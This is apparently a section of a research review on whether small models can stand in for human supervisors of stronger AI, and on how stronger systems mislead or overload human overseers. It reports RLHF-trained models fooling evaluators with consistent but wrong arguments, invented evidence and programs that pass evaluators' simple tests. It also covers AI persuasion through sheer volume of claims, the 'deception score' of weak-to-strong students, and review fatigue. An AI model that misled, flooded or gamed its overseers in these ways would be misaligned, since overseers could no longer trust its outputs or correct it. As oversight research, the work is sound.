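Human and GPT-4o labels were about equally useful, but this is weak evidence that small models can stand in for people. GPT-4o is not a small model, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the human data used in its training limit its judgment of helpfulness. If they are right, GPT-4o was partly imitating human raters. The answer key was also a majority vote among four people, so a student that copied a mistake most people make would be marked correct.

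In another task, people were much less accurate than the model, as children would be in Burns and colleagues' proposal to use them as supervisors. The labeler saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The student scored about 80% with correct labels and 79.7% with its own. Five annotators labeled 48 pairs as examples for the student's prompt and got 53.8% right, barely above chance. Unsurprisingly, these examples didn't bring out the student's full ability, because the labels contained almost no information and errors had little room to average out over 48 examples. No small model with the same accuracy labeled the same pairs, so the result can't show whether human errors are more harmful than a small model's.

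The pattern of errors did matter in a further comparison. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the student's own labels, and the student did better with its own. Burns and colleagues had found that random errors did less harm than a weak model's systematic ones. The two results needn't conflict. A student that copies its own labels loses nothing it already knew. Wen and colleagues also gave the labels as examples in a prompt, which probably gives random errors less chance to cancel out than training does.

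Human labels were essential when the students had no other way to learn what people wanted. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had the model choose the better of two poems. Without labels, it did no better than chance. The person's preference defines the right answer, so the person isn't a weak supervisor. A small model could represent that preference only if it had learned it from the person.

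In the most realistic test, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from production-quality human labels and one without human labels. The version without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. On average the two scored about the same, so a student can do well without a supervisor.

### A decisive test

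None of these studies trains one student on labels from unskilled people and on equally accurate labels from a small model. A test of the substitution would need at least five sets of labels for the same items:

| Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|
| True labels | Set the ceiling |
| Individual people's labels | Measure the real case |
| A small model's labels, with the same accuracy as the people's | Test whether human errors do more harm |
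| True labels with random errors at the same rate | Test whether any pattern in the errors does harm |
| The student's own labels | Test whether either supervisor adds anything |

The people and the small model should have the same accuracy on each type of item and within each class, since they could match overall but fail in different places. The answer key must not come from human votes. Some tasks should draw on knowledge that people have and the student lacks, or the test would measure only the harm that human labels do.

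Accuracy alone wouldn't explain the result, so the researchers should also report how often the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes and how often it correctly answers questions that the student trained on true labels gets wrong. Running the test with students of several sizes would show whether stronger models copy human errors more readily, as Burns and colleagues feared.

A second round should let people and small models investigate the items and label them again, with the same search engine, critic and time limit. If people improved more than the small model, the original experiments would have understated people's ability partly because the supervisors were passive, not just because of what the labelers knew. Comparing students trained on the original and new labels would show whether more accurate supervision also made the student more accurate.

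The study would be large but feasible. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on different data changed about 10% of its predictions. If two students disagree that often, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy requires roughly 2,000 test items, and more if results vary between training runs. Labels from five people on each of 2,000 training items would require 10,000 judgments. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, most of them from people who first had to read a debate or a consultancy.

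## Evidence that stronger systems influence or overload human overseers

An overseer who questions an AI system gives it a chance to influence the verdict. In the standard experiment, nobody argues with the small model, and it doesn't get tired or run out of time. Small-model experiments could therefore overstate what human overseers can achieve. A strong model's greater familiarity with human judgments could have the same effect.

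### Training a model to win approval

The weak-to-strong procedure also lacks RLHF's pressure to win the supervisor's approval. The student learns from labels on existing items, so it gets no feedback on which of its own answers the supervisor would accept. RLHF rewards the model's own answers, so it reinforces any habit that wins undeserved approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) unintentionally makes a model better at misleading people. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of nearly 4,000 words, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average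 of 34 tests per problem.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two rewards, one based on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected and the other on user preferences from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first studied how people checked the code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

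People then judged answers from before and after the training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, reward from Khan's data | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
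|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also made no less effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training and writing slightly more tests for them.

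When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and were far less likely to mislead people when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the misleading answers. A model trained on a small judge's approval would presumably learn to exploit that judge too, so researchers could include such training in small-model experiments.

The evaluators were weak overseers. They had far too little time to read the whole passage and got more than 40% of the two-choice questions wrong even before the training. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time limits, so careful experts might have been much harder to mislead.

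### What would expose the misleading answers

Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments often had noticeable flaws. One defended the first answer at the start and the second at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, which made people depend on those tests even more.

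Training an AI for approval can remove its inconsistencies and leave its mistakes. This weakens the argument that people can catch mistakes by looking for inconsistencies, as some of those who questioned GPT-3.5 did. However, the evaluators couldn't ask follow-up questions, and it is easier to write one consistent argument than to stay consistent under questioning.

Other defenses would work better against some of these tricks. Software that checks quotations against the passage, as in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, would expose invented ones. It wouldn't catch a genuine quotation taken out of context, but an opposing debater who has the passage could supply the missing context. An AI critic could suggest harder tests for programs. Detectors that read a model's internal activations may be less reliable. One worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code,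 but did little better than chance on the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems can also sway people when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

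The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After eight more hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

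When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost at once, it lost its lead but still moved opinions as far as the coached debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

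Persuasion seems to depend mainly on the number of factual claims. Across the groups of persuaders, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more than personalization or model size. Size alone may therefore not make a stronger model more persuasive, but any fast model can make more claims than an overseer has time to check.

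These results apply only partly to technical work, because a reviewer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Knowledge of the topic also helped a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a reviewer's approval takes effect immediately. The finding most likely to carry over is that people don't notice false claims in a fast stream of information, since an overseer reading a long technical justification is in much the same position.

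### Influence without an argument

An AI can influence experts without arguing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. Next to each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

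| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop overstates how much the wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone. But this task is much closer to technical oversight than a conversation about policy is. The results also partly support the reply that raters can be trained, since the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting the wrong suggestions. However, their experience came from years of practice rather than a training course, and even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

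Seeing an AI's reasoning may not protect human overseers from its influence. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a biased answer from a model often left physicians' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates are imprecise, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Overseers may also notice a mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of errors that were four points off and 29% of those two points off. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

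Suppose that reviewers with the same detection rates checked 1,000 verdicts from an AI that is right 85% of the time. They would object to 66 of the 150 wrong verdicts and 85 of the 850 correct ones, so reversing every verdict they objected to would make the results worse. It would improve them only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. The objections would still be a good guide to what to recheck, because the 15% of verdicts they covered would contain 44% of the errors.

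### Small supervisors have blind spots too

A stronger model can also make mistakes where a small supervisor is least able to detect them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had small models teach larger ones to prefer harmless replies, while giving the larger models a competing goal. In one version, the larger model was also rewarded for choosing harmful replies, and in another it also trained on examples of helpful replies.

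The competing goal made the student get some items wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues defined the deception score as the share of these new mistakes that fell on items the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. They counted a model as knowing an item if, after training on true labels, it gave the correct answer a confidence of at least 75%. In their first set of experiments, the score was generally about 20% or higher, and sometimes over 50% when the supervisor was the smallest model. It rose as the gap between the models widened.

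These are the mistakes that a weak supervisor would find hardest to catch, but "deception" may be the wrong word, since the student didn't argue with its supervisor and may not have been hiding anything. Part of the trend arises because a stronger model can answer more items that the supervisor can't, but Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than this set of items. Another possible cause is that a supervisor's labels tend to be least reliable where it has low confidence, so they would do least to counteract a competing goal there. This would also explain why training the student only on the supervisor's correct, confident labels didn't help, since those labels still gave no guidance on the low-confidence items. Adding a middle-sized model between supervisor and student lowered the score somewhat.

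Arguments can also mislead model judges, as the consultancy experiments showed, so the difference between people and small models lies in how often and by what means a stronger system misleads them. Researchers can use a small judge to study manipulation if they let the stronger model argue with it or train against its verdicts.

### When review falls behind

Haste and fatigue are harder to study with a small model, because its labeling doesn't get worse between the first item and the ten-thousandth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before the developers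 merge it.

By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level then, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
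| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' total attention seems to have stayed nearly fixed, even though the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once human review had begun. However, these measures would miss undiscovered defects. He et al. measured how much people reviewed, not how many errors they caught, and the AI reviewers may have made up for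 some of the lost human attention.

Light review is also common in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents. Some maintainers may have checked the code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without an explicit review.

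It is less clear whether AI-written code receives less attention than human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points in human review rates across more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code. Less review may be reasonable if the code is good. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found bug-causing changes in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods studied.

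AI can help with reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers surveyed had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the results didn't suggest that this solved the problem of having too much to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, auditing past decisions, having people regularly practice without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. These proposals are sensible, but a company would need to plant known errors in the work to find out whether the changes help reviewers catch more of them.

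### How predictable human judgments are

Burns and colleagues also feared that a strong model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a rule that accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, while true correctness had a correlation of 0.49. The correlation between two people's ratings was only slightly higher than the rule's, at 0.63. The rule therefore predicted people's judgments better than true correctness did, so a student trained on the ratings can fit them better by learning the rule than by learning which programs work.

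The rule explained only about 55% of the variation in evaluators' shared judgment, and correctness explained about 38%. These figures account for chance variation in people's ratings, which would limit even a perfect prediction of the shared judgment to a correlation of about 0.79 (the square root of 0.63) with one person's ratings. People can be less predictable on other tasks. For example, GPT-4o often disagreed with them about the COVID-19 claims.

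None of these figures compares people with small models. A small model can give the same label every time it sees an item, so its labels may be easier to predict than those of one inconsistent person. A student can more easily learn mistakes that many people share, such as trusting a program that passes simple tests. Prior knowledge of people might help the student learn these mistakes sooner, but only slightly sooner according to the earlier Bayesian calculation. The experiment proposed in the previous section would train the same student on equally accurate labels from people and from a small model, and show whose mistakes it learns more easily.

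### When interaction helps more than it exposes

Interaction lets the overseer gather evidence, but it also lets the AI influence the overseer. Developers can partly separate these effects. Jain and colleagues found that raters benefited from search results when they didn't see the AI's conclusions, and a limit on message length and speed cut the AI's effect on policy opinions from about 14 points to 10. An overseer could search, run code and ask short questions without reading the AI's long defense of its answer.

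Evaluators seem to catch more errors when they can run independent checks than when they can only read, though they still miss many. After the model's training, evaluators who could run the code still rejected about 52% of the wrong programs, while those who could only read the passage rejected 30–35% of the wrong answers. This is only a rough comparison, because the tasks, time limits and evaluators all differed. The programs were also a hard case for active oversight, because training had rewarded the model for passing the kind of test that people usually write. Developers could keep some checks out of training and use them only for audits, so that the model has no chance to learn what passes them.

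Opposing debaters can expose a misleading argument, but they also give the overseer more to read. Reviewers who have time to comment on only three pull requests a month can't judge a debate about every change. Interacting with the AI probably helps overseers more than it exposes them to its influence when they have time, a way to check claims independently, and few enough cases to examine. Interaction may well do more harm than good for a hurried reviewer who relies on the AI's own explanation. In that case, an experiment with a passive small model would make human oversight look better than it is.
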